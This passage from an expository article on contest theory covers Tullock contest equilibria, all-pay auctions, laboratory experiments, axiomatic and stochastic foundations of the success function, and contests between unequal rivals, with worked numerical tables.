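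Because this equilibrium leaves gaps between the possible efforts, equal rivals who spend heavily either match each other or end up well apart. At r = 3, if at least one of them spends 60.1, their efforts are either equal or at least 45.7 apart. A contestant who spends 60.1 against 14.4 has a 98.7 per cent chance of winning, but has spent four times as much. As r rises, the larger efforts move closer together and a smaller lead becomes decisive. At r = 10, spending 83.9 against 61.8 gives a 95.5 per cent chance of winning.

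In 2014 Ewerhart left open whether other random equilibria might exist. *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (Ewerhart, 2024) proves that the two-player contest has exactly one random equilibrium.

### The all-pay auction as the limit

As r grows without bound, the contest becomes an all-pay auction. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, explain why no fixed bids can be an equilibrium. Anyone who bids a positive amount below the top bid loses that money and would do better to bid nothing. If several contestants tie for the top bid, each would gain by adding a cent. A contestant alone at the top could bid less and still win. If nobody bids, any contestant could win the prize by bidding a cent.

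In equilibrium, each of two contestants draws a bid at random between 0 and the value of the prize, V, with every amount equally likely. If the prize is 100 and B bids this way, a bid of 30 by A wins 30 per cent of the time, so its expected reward is 30, the same as the bid. This holds for every bid up to 100. Each contestant spends 50 on average, so their combined spending averages 100, the full value of the prize.

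With n equal contestants, the probability that a contestant bids x or less is

(x / V)^(1/(n − 1))

Each contestant then bids V/n on average, so the expected total is V regardless of the number of contestants. As that number grows, most bids become very small. With a prize of 100, half of all bids are below 25 when there are three contestants and below 0.2 when there are ten. Hillman and Samet also find equilibria in which some contestants never bid, but the others still spend the full prize on average as long as there are at least two of them. The early writers' assumption that rivals spend the full value of a rent is therefore correct on average when the highest spender always wins, even with only two rivals.

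These averages can also hold when the exponent is finite. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, prove that a broad class of contests has an equilibrium with complete dissipation. Their main condition concerns the percentage rise in a contestant's chance of winning when effort rises by 1 per cent. In the Tullock contest this is r(1 − p), which also set the limit on fixed efforts above. When r is 2 or more, two equal rivals each spend half the prize on average, win half the time and expect a payoff of zero, as in the all-pay auction.

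Alcalde and Dahm's earlier working paper, *All-pay auction equilibria in contests*, describes such predictions as very robust to the details of the contest. Ewerhart's results show that this holds only for the averages. In the all-pay auction, every bid between 0 and the prize is equally good, while at r = 3 most of those bids lose money. *Success in contests* shows that this difference fades as a contest approaches an all-pay auction, because the contest's equilibria approach the auction's.

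### An option to stay out

Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi look for a simpler solution at exponents above 2. In their version, each of two contestants decides at random whether to enter, and spends a fixed amount if they do. If neither enters, nobody gets the prize.

Suppose B enters with probability q. A's effort affects the outcome only when B enters, so A's best effort is q × rV/4. A is willing to randomise only if entering has an expected payoff of zero, the same as staying out:

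q × V/2 + (1 − q) × V − q × rV/4 = 0

q = 4 / (2 + r)

Effort on entering = rV / (2 + r)

In Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi's equilibrium, with r = 3 and a prize of 100, each contestant enters 80 per cent of the time and spends 60 when entering. This is very close to Ewerhart's 79 per cent and 60.1. In effect, they replace the occasional small efforts in his equilibrium with zero.

That replacement has large effects at higher exponents:

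| Exponent r | Chance that each enters | Effort on entering | Average total effort | Chance that nobody enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50 | 100 | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 60 | 96 | 4% |
| 4 | 67% | 66.7 | 88.9 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 33% | 83.3 | 55.6 | 44.4% |

Dissipation peaks at r = 2 and then falls, whereas in the original contest it stays at 100 per cent. Average spending and the expected value of the unclaimed prize always add up to V. Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi call the unclaimed part a "lost treasure". Whether society loses anything depends on the prize. Society loses nothing when no firm applies for an import licence that would only have transferred money to its holder, but patients may go without a new drug if no company looks for it.

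Ewerhart doubts that models of this kind necessarily solve the original contest, and a small calculation supports him. At r = 3, each contestant stays out 20 per cent of the time. If contestants could spend any amount, A could spend one cent and win whenever B stayed out, for an expected reward of about 20. Both would want to do this, so the equilibrium would no longer hold. It holds only if entering requires a minimum effort of just over 26 at r = 3, and more than two thirds of the prize at r = 10.

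Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2006), in *Crowding-out in Productive and Redistributive Rent-Seeking*, add a minimum entry effort and allow any number of contestants. They argue that lobbying for a permit or developing a product usually takes some minimum effort to yield anything. When the exponent is high relative to the number of contestants, an extra contestant makes each of the others enter less often, and expected total spending can fall. In the proportional contest, by contrast, total effort always rises with the number of contestants.

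### What people spent at different exponents

Millner and Pratt ran an early experiment on the exponent in 1989. Two people competed for a prize of 8, with r = 1 in one treatment and r = 3 in the other. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries retell the results:

| | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort predicted by Millner and Pratt | 2 | 6 |
| Average effort observed | 2.24 | 3.34 |
| Dissipation predicted by Millner and Pratt | 50% | 150% |
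| Dissipation observed | 56% | 84% |

The prediction of 6 at r = 3 came from the formula rV/4, which doesn't apply above r = 2. In the random equilibrium for unrestricted efforts, each person would spend 4 on average, so the observed 3.34 was about a sixth too low rather than nearly half, as it had appeared.

Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*, find another fault in Millner and Pratt's study, which let people make a series of decisions within a time limit instead of choosing once. That makes the experiment a poor test of the standard contest, but brings it closer to Tullock's story of contestants who keep adding to their spending. Even so, average spending stayed below the value of the prize.

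Potters and colleagues ran an experiment in Amsterdam comparing the proportional contest with the all-pay auction. The prize was 13 points, and each person had 15 points to spend in every round. Sixty-six people played the proportional contest and 50 played the auction. Everyone played 30 rounds, each against a randomly chosen opponent, and could consult a table of expected earnings. The predictions below account for the restriction that people could spend only whole points.

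| | Predicted | All rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proportional contest** | | | |
| Average effort | 3 | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Dissipation | 46% | 78% | 69% |
| Total exceeded the prize | 0% | 21% | 13% |
| **All-pay auction** | | | |
| Average effort | 6 | 5.96 | 5.87 |
| Dissipation | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| Total exceeded the prize | 39% | 38% | 35% |

The most common effort in the proportional contest was 3, as predicted, but many people spent far more. Overspending declined with experience but did not disappear. In the auction, the averages and the frequency of overspending were close to the theory's predictions from the start.

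Average effort should have been twice as high in the contest where the highest effort was certain to win as in the other contest, but in the last ten rounds it was only 30 per cent higher. Effort in the auction matched the prediction well overall, but individual behaviour varied a good deal. In equilibrium each person should have chosen every whole number from 0 to 12 equally often, and the researchers could statistically reject that pattern for 43 of the 50 people.

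## Why the formula takes this form

Tullock's formula describes a raffle exactly, but lobbying campaigns and lawsuits don't choose winners by drawing tickets. Economists have looked for better reasons to use the formula in such cases. Some list properties that any reasonable contest should have and show that only this formula has them all. Others start from a process, such as a search for the best invention, and show that it leads to the formula.

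### Skaperdas's axioms

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, worked from a list of properties, or axioms. To illustrate them, suppose again that three firms spend 30, 20 and 50 in a proportional contest, which gives them a 30%, 20% and 50% chance of winning.

One axiom requires that the contestants' chances of winning add up to 1 and that anyone who spends something has some chance. An all-pay auction breaks this axiom because the firms that spend 30 and 20 are certain to lose.

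A contestant's chance of winning rises with their own effort and falls as anyone else's rises. If the first firm raises its effort from 30 to 50, its chance goes from 30 to 41.7 per cent, and the second firm's drops from 20 to 16.7 per cent.

Under the **equal treatment** axiom, only effort affects the chances of winning, so if the first two firms swapped efforts, they would swap chances. An official who favours domestic firms breaks this axiom.

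**Consistency** requires that, once a firm is known to have lost, the others have the same chances as if it had never entered. Suppose three firms have chances of 30, 20 and 50 per cent, and news leaks out that the third has lost. The first two now have chances of 60 and 40 per cent. The formula gives the same chances for a contest between those two alone, since 30/(30 + 20) is 60 per cent.

**Independence** means that if only the first two firms compete, the third firm's effort has no effect on their chances. This could fail if an official judged two applications by the standard of a third that a firm had withdrawn. Rai and Sarin (2007) point out in *Generalized Contest Success Functions* that consistency alone doesn't rule this out.

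**Scale invariance.** If the firms spend 300, 200 and 500 instead, their chances stay the same.

Consistency and independence together make up an axiom that Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 in a theory of how individuals choose between options.

### From the axioms to the power form

Without scale invariance, the axioms already imply that contestants hold something like raffle tickets. Pick one contestant, C, and fix C's effort. By independence, A's odds in a contest against C alone depend only on A's effort x, so call them f(x). B's odds against C are f(y) in the same way. By consistency, these ratios stay the same when all three compete, so the chances of A, B and C are in the proportions f(x) : f(y) : 1. Since they add up to 1,

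A's chance = f(x) / (f(x) + f(y) + 1)

The 1 is C's own number of tickets. Equal treatment means f is the same function for everyone, and it rises with effort because more effort improves a contestant's chance of winning.

Hirshleifer's logistic rule also has this form, with f(x) = e^(kx). Skaperdas derives it by replacing scale invariance with the requirement that adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves their chances of winning unchanged. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of rules that satisfy a mixture of the two requirements.

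For tickets, scale invariance requires that

f(λx) / f(λy) = f(x) / f(y)

f(λx) / f(x) = f(λy) / f(y)

Multiplying effort by λ therefore multiplies tickets by a factor that depends on λ but not on the starting effort. If an effort of 1 earns one ticket and doubling effort quadruples the tickets, then efforts of 2, 4 and 8 earn 4, 16 and 64 tickets. Multiplying effort by √2 twice doubles it and quadruples the tickets, so each multiplication by √2 must double the tickets. Repeating this argument with smaller steps gives f(x) = x² at points as close together as we like, and f must also equal x² between them because it always increases with effort. If doubling effort multiplied tickets by some other factor above 1, the same argument would give another power, x^r.

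These axioms do not determine the exponent r. Only r = 1 also keeps the other contestants' chances of winning unchanged when two contestants shift effort between themselves, a property that Yu studied. Anyone who accepts this property too has an argument for the proportional contest. The drawback of scale invariance is that the chances of winning jump at zero effort.

### The weak point in the list

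Corchón finds the other ticket axioms reasonable but consistency debatable, and gives an example from sport. Three teams play each other twice, with three points for a win and one for a draw. Team 1 always gets four points from its two matches with Team 2, and Team 2 gets one. Team 2 always wins both matches against Team 3. When Team 1 plays Team 3, one of them wins both matches, and each is equally likely to be the winner.

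| Who wins when Teams 1 and 3 meet | Team 1's points | Team 2's points | Team 3's points | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | Team 2 |
| Team 1 | 10 | 7 | 0 | Team 1 |

Teams 1 and 2 each have an even chance of winning the league, and Team 3 has none. Under consistency, removing Team 3 should not change those chances. But without Team 3, Team 1 would always win.

The ticket form can also fail when contestants don't know who will judge them. Suppose one official compares applications with r = 1 and another with r = 2, and each is equally likely to get the case. If firm A spends 2 and firm B spends 1, A's chance is the average of 66.7 and 80 per cent, or 73.3, which is 2.75 times B's. If a third firm enters and spends 10, A's chance becomes only 2.2 times B's. Choosing between the officials at random therefore violates the axioms, even though each official satisfies all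 of them. Corchón reports a similar result from his work with Matthias Dahm, that the ticket form is unlikely to arise when three or more contestants are unsure what type of decision-maker they face.

With only two contestants, consistency and independence impose no restriction, because there is no smaller contest to compare. The average of the two officials then satisfies every other axiom, including scale invariance, without being a power form. Twice the effort gives A 2.75 times B's chance, so under a power form four times the effort would give 2.75², or 7.6 times, but the average gives 6.7 times. The axioms therefore don't imply Tullock's formula for a contest that could only ever have two players, and Yu notes that the proofs need at least three.

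### Without equal treatment, or without full scale invariance

Riis and Clark (1997), in *Contest success functions*, drop equal treatment and keep Luce's axiom and scale invariance. Each contestant i then has a weight aᵢ:

i's chance = aᵢxᵢ^r / (a₁x₁^r + … + aₙxₙ^r)

If an official counts a domestic firm's effort double, then at r = 1 the firm's effort of 30 counts as 60 against a foreign rival's 20, and its chance of winning is 75 per cent instead of 60 per cent. The weights can differ between firms, but r is the same for everyone, because doubling all efforts must multiply everyone's tickets by the same factor.

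Rai and Sarin let each contestant make several kinds of investment and treat talent as an investment that is already fixed. Two contestants who make equal effort but differ in talent can then have different chances of winning, even though the same rule applies to both.

Yu relaxes scale invariance instead. The new axiom concerns how much one contestant's effort reduces another's chance of winning. In Yu's earlier example, three contestants make efforts of 2, 1 and 0, and each has one free ticket. If the first contestant did nothing, the second would have two of four tickets, or a 1/2 chance. The first contestant's effort reduces that chance by one third, to two of six. The second contestant's effort reduces the first's chance by one sixth, from 3/5 to 1/2.

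| Efforts | Fall in the second's chance caused by the first | Fall in the first's chance caused by the second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2 |

The chances themselves change when all efforts double, but the ratio of the two falls stays at 2. Yu requires only that this ratio stay the same. Together with Luce's axiom and the axiom that more effort helps, the requirement implies that contestant i's tickets are

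bᵢ + aᵢxᵢ^r

Here bᵢ is the head start. To recover contests without head starts, Yu adds an axiom that treats a contestant who invests nothing the same as one who is absent. The Tullock contest's harsh treatment of people who invest nothing is therefore a separate assumption, and someone could reject it while keeping much of the rest.

### The best of many draws

The axioms describe the results of a contest but not how it works. *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1996) starts from a research tournament in which a sponsor pays a fixed prize for the best invention. Each unit of research effort is one independent draw from the same distribution of quality.

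Suppose A makes three draws and B makes one. Any of the four draws is equally likely to be the best, so A has a 3/4 chance of winning. To check this by calculation, give each draw a score q for its rank in the distribution, so that all scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely. B wins with a score of q if all three of A's scores are below q, which happens with probability q³. Averaging over all possible values of q gives

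B's chance = ∫₀¹ q³ dq = 1/4

With x draws for A and y for B, A's best score has density x·q^(x−1), and all of B's draws fall below it with probability q^y:

A's chance = ∫₀¹ x·q^(x−1)·q^y dq = x / (x + y)

The distribution of quality drops out of the formula because only the order of the draws matters. But the result does depend on the draws being independent and equally good. If A's three attempts all repeat the same idea, they count as one, and A's chance falls to 1/2. If each of A's attempts is as good as the best of two of B's, the three count as six, and A's chance rises to 6/7. Such differences in quality are one source of the weights in Riis and Clark's formula.

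Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, compare the Tullock contest with two kinds of research competition. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe these results in *Contest Functions*. In the first kind, firms draw designs of random value, and the firm with the best design wins that design's value. The prize therefore grows, on average, with the total number of draws. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of four draws is worth 0.80 on average and the best of eight 0.89. Baye and Hoppe show that a suitable distribution of values turns this into a contest for a fixed prize, although firms can still make only whole numbers of draws.

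In the second kind, a patent race, a fixed prize goes to whoever succeeds first. Suppose A's chance of a breakthrough is a constant rate of 0.3 per year and B's is 0.1. A has a 75 per cent chance of being first. If the firms discount future money at 5 per cent a year, A's reward is worth 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05), or 66.7 per cent of the prize, and B's is worth 22.2 per cent. The discount rate has the same effect as a ticket held by the organiser. As the discount rate approaches zero, the race becomes a Tullock contest, provided that r is at most 1 and the prize isn't too large.

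These models firmly support using the formula for research and for Bitcoin mining, where each guess succeeds or fails independently of the others. Their support is weaker for lobbying, where it is unclear what would count as a random draw.

### Luck and the exponent

Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, derives other exponents from luck. Each contestant's performance is their effort multiplied by a random amount of luck, and the best performance wins. Suppose luck is at most t with probability e^(−1/t^r), which Jia calls an inverse exponential distribution. A contestant with effort x performs at level t or below when their luck is at most t/x, so

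Chance of performing at t or below = e^(−x^r/t^r) = [e^(−1/t^r)]^(x^r)

The right-hand side is also the chance that x^r independent draws of luck are all at most t. Effort of x is therefore equivalent to x^r draws, and the best-draw argument gives Tullock's general formula. With three or more contestants, no other distribution of independent luck gives this formula. Fu and Lu (2008), in *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests*, show a similar equivalence for contests that rank everyone by noisy performance and give several prizes.

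In this model, a higher r means less luck. The table compares a contestant's luck on a good day, which they exceed one time in ten, with their luck on a bad day, which they exceed nine times in ten.

| Exponent r | Performance on a good day compared with a bad day |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 478 times |
| 1 | 21.9 times |
| 2 | 4.7 times |
| 5 | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 1.4 times |

At r = 1, luck varies so much that it easily swamps a 10 per cent lead in effort.

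The exact distribution of luck matters less when two contestants have similar strength. Suppose the logarithm of luck follows a normal bell curve, with a spread that gives a 66.7 per cent chance to a contestant who exerts twice the rival's effort, as in the proportional contest. Four times the effort then gives an 80.6 per cent chance, compared with 80 in the proportional contest, and ten times gives 92.4, compared with 90.9. The relative difference is larger for outsiders. A contestant who exerts a hundredth of the rival's effort has a 1 per cent chance in the proportional contest but only 0.2 per cent with the bell curve.

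Luck can also add to effort instead of multiplying it. If luck then follows one common distribution, the result is the logistic rule, in which the chances of winning depend on differences in effort rather than ratios. The choice between ratios and differences therefore depends partly on whether luck scales with effort.

The formula can also arise when the decision involves no luck. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Corchón and Dahm in which an official has a private leaning θ, and the contestants know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The official chooses A if (1 − θ)x is greater than θy, which happens when θ is below x/(x + y). At efforts of 30 and 20, the firms therefore see A as having a 60 per cent chance of winning. But other assumptions about the official's preferences lead to almost any other reasonable rule for two contestants, so this model shows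 only that the formula is possible.

### What depends on the formula

Sorokin and Matros argue that several familiar conclusions of contest theory come from the Tullock formula and similar rules, and don't hold for contests in general. Their argument concerns how a leader's effort affects the rival who is behind. Suppose B spends 20 in the proportional contest for a prize of 100. B's marginal return is 1.25 when A also spends 20, 1.20 when A spends 30, and 0.94 when A spends 60. Once A is ahead, B's next unit of effort earns less as A spends more. They call this suppression and prove that the Tullock contest has it at every exponent.

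In other contests, they argue, a leader's effort could make the follower's effort more productive, which they call empowerment. When patents are weak, for example, a leading firm's discoveries leak out and help its rival's research. To allow both cases, they add a term to the polynomial rule described earlier. With the same constants as before,

A's chance = 1/2 + (x − y) × [0.02 − 0.0002(x + y) + cxy]

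A positive c means suppression and a negative c means empowerment. Under these formulas, two equal rivals for a prize of 100 spend the following amounts.

| c, in millionths | Type of contest | Effort of each |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | Empowerment | 20 |
| 0 | Neither | 25 |
| 3 | Suppression | 33.3 |
| 4 | Suppression | 50 |
| 8 | Strong suppression | 25 on average, for example 0 or 50 with equal odds |

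Average effort here peaks and then falls as c rises, whereas in the Tullock contest the average effort of two equal rivals never falls as r rises.

Contestants' uncertainty about each other's costs also moves average effort in opposite directions, lowering it under suppression and raising it under empowerment. An organiser who wants high effort should therefore keep contestants from privately learning their own costs in a suppressive contest, and let them learn everything in an empowering one.

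This is a good reason not to apply the Tullock contest's predictions about secrecy to an industry where research leaks. It is weaker evidence about how often those predictions fail, because Sorokin and Matros argue that certain patent races and elections are empowering but don't measure whether they are. They also acknowledge that their model uses a single number to represent a whole set of institutions and has no sequence of moves, although leaks between firms take time. Their rule isn't scale invariant, so the same constants would give different results for a larger prize.

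When two equal contestants are in an equilibrium with fixed, positive efforts, a one-unit lead in effort produces a payoff gap of about 1 under any smooth rule that always awards the whole prize. In such an equilibrium, each contestant's next unit of effort must earn exactly what it costs, which is 1. If A then spends one unit more than B, A's reward rises by about 1, B's falls by about 1, and A pays 1 for the extra unit, so A finishes about 1 ahead. At efforts of 26 and 25, the polynomial rule with c = 0 gives a payoff gap of 0.96, the same as in the proportional contest. In the Tullock contest at r = 2, with efforts of 51 and 50, the gap is 0.98. For equal rivals under these smooth rules, a small lead can produce a much larger gap only when they are away from such an equilibrium or when none exists.

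## Contestants of unequal strength

Rivals are seldom equal. One firm may value a licence more than another does, or it may employ better lobbyists. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) calls the first advantage motivation and the second strength. In the proportional contest, when each side chooses its best level of effort, either advantage produces a percentage difference in payoffs larger than the advantage itself.

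### A higher value counts three times

Suppose the licence is worth v₁ to firm A and v₂ to firm B, and r = 1. In equilibrium each firm's marginal return is 1:

v₁ × y / (x + y)² = 1

v₂ × x / (x + y)² = 1

The two left-hand sides must be equal, so x / y = v₁ / v₂. The firms' efforts are in the same ratio as their values, and so are their chances of winning:

A's chance p₁ = v₁ / (v₁ + v₂)

B's chance p₂ = v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

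Since y / (x + y) is B's chance, the first condition also says that total effort is v₁p₂. A's own effort is p₁ of that total, so

A's payoff = v₁p₁ − p₁ × v₁p₂ = v₁p₁(1 − p₂) = v₁p₁²

A's payoff = v₁³ / (v₁ + v₂)²

B's payoff = v₂³ / (v₁ + v₂)²

The ratio of the contestants' payoffs is the cube of the ratio of their values. If A values the licence at 120 and B at 100, A spends 29.8 and B spends 24.8, and their payoffs are 35.7 and 20.7. A 20 per cent higher value therefore gives A a 73 per cent higher payoff. With values of 200 and 100, the payoffs are 88.9 and 11.1, a ratio of 8 to 1.

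A values the prize more than B does, which raises A's payoff relative to B's in three ways. A gains more when it wins, wins more often, and spends a smaller share of its expected winnings. If A values the prize at 120 and B values it at 100, A spends 45.5 per cent of its expected winnings and B spends 54.5 per cent.

The standard Tullock contest magnifies small advantages only modestly. If two contestants value the prize at 101 and 100, their payoffs are 25.5 and 24.8, so a 1 per cent difference in value becomes a 3 per cent difference in payoff.

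### A lower cost counts only twice

Suppose both firms value the licence at V, but a unit of effort costs c₁ for A and c₂ for B. Each firm's marginal return must equal its unit cost, which gives c₁x = c₂y. Both firms therefore spend the same amount, as *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* points out, and the firm with the lower unit cost gets more effort for its money. A's chance of winning is c₂ / (c₁ + c₂), and its payoff is V times the square of that chance.

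When the firms differ in cost instead of in how much they value the prize, the ratio of their payoffs is only the square of the cost ratio. Suppose the prize is 100, B's effort costs 1 a unit, and A's costs 0.83, so that B's cost is 1.2 times A's. A's chance of winning is 54.5 per cent, the same as when it valued the prize at 120. Each firm spends 24.8, and the payoffs are 29.8 for A and 20.7 for B, a ratio of 1.44 instead of 1.73.

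Effort and chances of winning depend only on each contestant's cost divided by its value. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) extends this result to any number of contestants. A 20 per cent advantage in cost therefore has the same effect on who wins as a 20 per cent advantage in value. But a contestant with a higher value also wins a more valuable prize, which supplies the third factor in the cube. More effective effort works like a lower cost. If each unit of A's effort bought 1.2 tickets instead of one, the payoffs would again be 29.8 and 20.7.

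### Unequal values at other exponents

The earlier formula for equilibrium effort, V × r × p(1 − p), still holds at other exponents if each contestant's own value replaces V. Fu and Wu (2018), in *On the Optimal Design of Lottery Contests*, build their analysis on it. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for both of two contestants, so their efforts are again in the ratio of their values, and

p₁ = v₁^r / (v₁^r + v₂^r)

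A's payoff = v₁p₁(1 − r × p₂)

B's payoff = v₂p₂(1 − r × p₁)

As before, nobody will knowingly spend more than they expect to win. The weaker contestant reaches that limit first, so the formulas hold only if r × p₁ ≤ 1, or

r ≤ 1 + (v₂ / v₁)^r

Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, established the necessary and sufficient condition for a unique equilibrium in fixed efforts. The exponent r can be at most 2 when two rivals value the prize equally, 1.73 when they value it at 120 and 100, and 1.38 when one values it twice as much as the other. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) gives an equivalent condition, that anyone who exerts effort in such an equilibrium must have at least a (r − 1) / r chance of winning. At r = 1.5, that minimum is one third, so a rival who values the prize at less than 63 per cent of the favourite's value can't sustain a fixed effort.

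The table shows what happens when A values the prize at 120 and B at 100.

| Exponent r | A's chance | A's payoff | B's payoff | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.3% | 47.8 | 35.2 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 54.5% | 35.7 | 20.7 | 15.0 |
| 1.5 | 56.8% | 24.0 | 6.4 | 17.6 |
| 1.7 | 57.7% | 19.4 | 0.8 | 18.6 |
| Without limit (all-pay auction) | 58.3% | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |

In the all-pay auction, B never bids more than 100. A could bid slightly above 100, win for certain and keep almost 20. In equilibrium, A picks a bid at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and earns 20 on average. B bids nothing one time in six and otherwise bids the same way A does. B earns zero on average, although it values the prize only a sixth less than A does.

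As with equal rivals, a contest with a little randomness can have the same payoffs as the all-pay auction. *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart, 2017) gives conditions under which this is true in every equilibrium.

The payoff gap grows by only a third, from 15 to 20, between r = 1 and the all-pay auction. The ratio of the payoffs changes far more because fiercer competition reduces both payoffs by a large amount, and B's was smaller to begin with. For nearly equal rivals, a 1 per cent advantage in value makes the favourite's payoff about (2 + r) / (2 − r) per cent higher than the other's, which is 3 per cent at r = 1 and 7 per cent at r = 1.5.

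### Three or more contestants

Write X for total effort. At r = 1, anyone who exerts effort has a marginal return of v × (1 − p) / X. Setting this equal to 1 gives

p = 1 − X / v

A contestant whose value is X or less stays out. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, call this relation a share function and use it for a short proof that there is only one equilibrium. Every active contestant's share falls as X rises, so the shares can add up to 1 at only one level of X. If m contestants are active,

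X = (m − 1) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₘ)

Effort of contestant i = X(1 − X / vᵢ)

Payoff of contestant i = (vᵢ − X)² / vᵢ

Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants*, solved the contest for differences in both value and ability. To find who takes part, start with the two highest values and work out X. Then add the next contestant if their value is above X, recalculate, and continue until someone's value is too low. If unit costs also differ, v / c replaces v in the formulas for X and effort, and the payoff becomes (v − cX)² / v. (The payoff formula that Díaz-García and colleagues print, v − cX, leaves out the cost of effort.)

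Suppose two contestants each value a prize at 100. On their own they spend 50 in total, so a third contestant who values it at 50 or less spends nothing. A third who values it at 60 enters, and total spending rises to 54.5. The newcomer has a 9.1 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. The other two contestants' expected payoffs each fall from 25 to 20.7, a combined loss of 8.7.

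A given advantage also makes a larger percentage difference when there is more competition. In the next table, one contestant values the prize at 120 and the others value it at 100.

| Rivals with a value of 100 | Favourite's payoff | Each rival's payoff | Payoff gap | Ratio of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.7 | 20.7 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 20.3 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 3.9 |
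| 9 | 6.8 | 0.72 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| 99 | 3.6 | 0.007 | 3.6 | 519 |

As the number of rivals grows, the ratio of the favourite's payoff to each rival's rises sharply, but the difference between them shrinks. With 99 rivals, the favourite earns over 500 times as much as each of them, but its payoff is only 3.6.

Several strong contestants can keep weaker ones from competing at all. By Cornes and Hartley's formula, the number needed is the strong contestants' value for the prize divided by the difference between that value and the weaker contestants' value. For values of 120 and 100, that is 120 / 20, or six. Six contestants who value the prize at 120 spend 100 between them, which keeps out everyone whose value is 100 or less, but leaves each of the six with an expected payoff of only 3.3 after spending.

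People who can choose where to compete have a reason to avoid strong opponents. Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, study online platforms where workers choose among contests for jobs such as designing a logo. In a simple version of their model, workers choose one at a time, starting with those who value winning most. Each takes the best option given the earlier choices, and afterwards nobody wants to switch. With two identical contests and workers who value the prize at 100, 100 and 60, the first two go to different contests. The third joins one of these two workers and earns 8.4, compared with 0.5 if all three competed together. The worker left alone wins without any effort, which is bad for the client.

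### Why the weaker side holds back

With two contestants at r = 1, B's effort is v₁v₂² / (v₁ + v₂)². If B's value stays at 100 and A's rises, their efforts change as follows.

| A's value | A's effort | B's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 120 | 29.8 | 24.8 | 54.5 |
| 200 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| 1,000 | 82.6 | 8.3 | 90.9 |

B holds back because of the suppression that Sorokin and Matros describe, even though its own value hasn't changed. A reacts in the opposite way. Nti shows that when the underdog's value rises, both sides try harder, because a favourite who is only slightly ahead has to defend the lead.

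Economists often call this the discouragement effect and conclude that unequal contests produce less effort. In the table, however, total effort rises, because A values the prize more and adds more effort than B withdraws. Total effort falls if B becomes weaker instead. If both value the prize at 100 and B's unit cost doubles, each side's spending falls from 25 to 22.2, and B gets only half as much effort for each unit it spends.

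Unequal values could help explain why political spending is small. When A's value is 1,000, the two contestants together spend only 9 per cent of what the prize is worth to A. Hillman and Riley (1989) argue in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* that differences in value deter those with less at stake, which would explain both the small number of active lobbyists and their low spending. But the differences would have to be very large to account for the smallest ratios in the American figures. Two rivals would spend only 0.1 per cent of the favourite's value if the other valued the prize at about a thousandth as much.

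A weak contestant can also face overconfident rivals. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, find that such rivals can keep a rational player out of the contest.

When contestants value the prize differently, value is also lost whenever the one who values it less wins. If A values a licence at 120 and B values it at 100, B wins 45.5 per cent of the time, and each of those wins loses 20 in value. The average loss is 9.1, on top of the 54.5 spent on effort. B could remove the loss by selling the licence to A afterwards, but Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues warn that the prospect of resale can make contestants fight harder, sometimes by enough to outweigh the gain.

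### Handicaps

An organiser who wants more effort can change how much each contestant's effort counts. Fu and Wu give several examples of attempts to balance a competition, such as governments favouring small firms in public purchasing and table tennis officials enlarging the ball to limit the dominance of Chinese players.

For two contestants at r = 1, total effort is p₁(1 − p₁)(v₁ + v₂), which is greatest when each has an even chance of winning. If A values the prize at 120 and B at 100, the organiser can even the chances by counting each unit of A's effort as five sixths of a unit. A then spends 30 and B spends 25. This raises total effort only from 54.5 to 55, but it affects the payoffs more, with A's falling from 35.7 to 30 and B's rising from 20.7 to 25. With values of 400 and 100, evening the chances raises total effort much more, from 80 to 125.

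With three or more unequal contestants, a full handicap is too large. The next table uses Fu and Wu's formulas for contestants who value the prize at 100, 100 and 60.

| Each unit of the third's effort counts as | Third's chance | Total effort | Payoff of each favourite | Third's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no handicap) | 9.1% | 54.5 | 20.7 | 0.5 |
| 1.46 (most effort) | 27.3% | 58.2 | 13.2 | 4.5 |
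| 1.67 (equal chances) | 33.3% | 57.8 | 11.1 | 6.7 |

Equal chances would give too much of the prize to the person who values it least and so works least for it. Fu and Wu also show that an organiser who wants to maximise total effort always keeps at least three contestants active when three or more are available. A third contestant who values the prize at 40, and would otherwise stay out, should therefore get enough help to compete.

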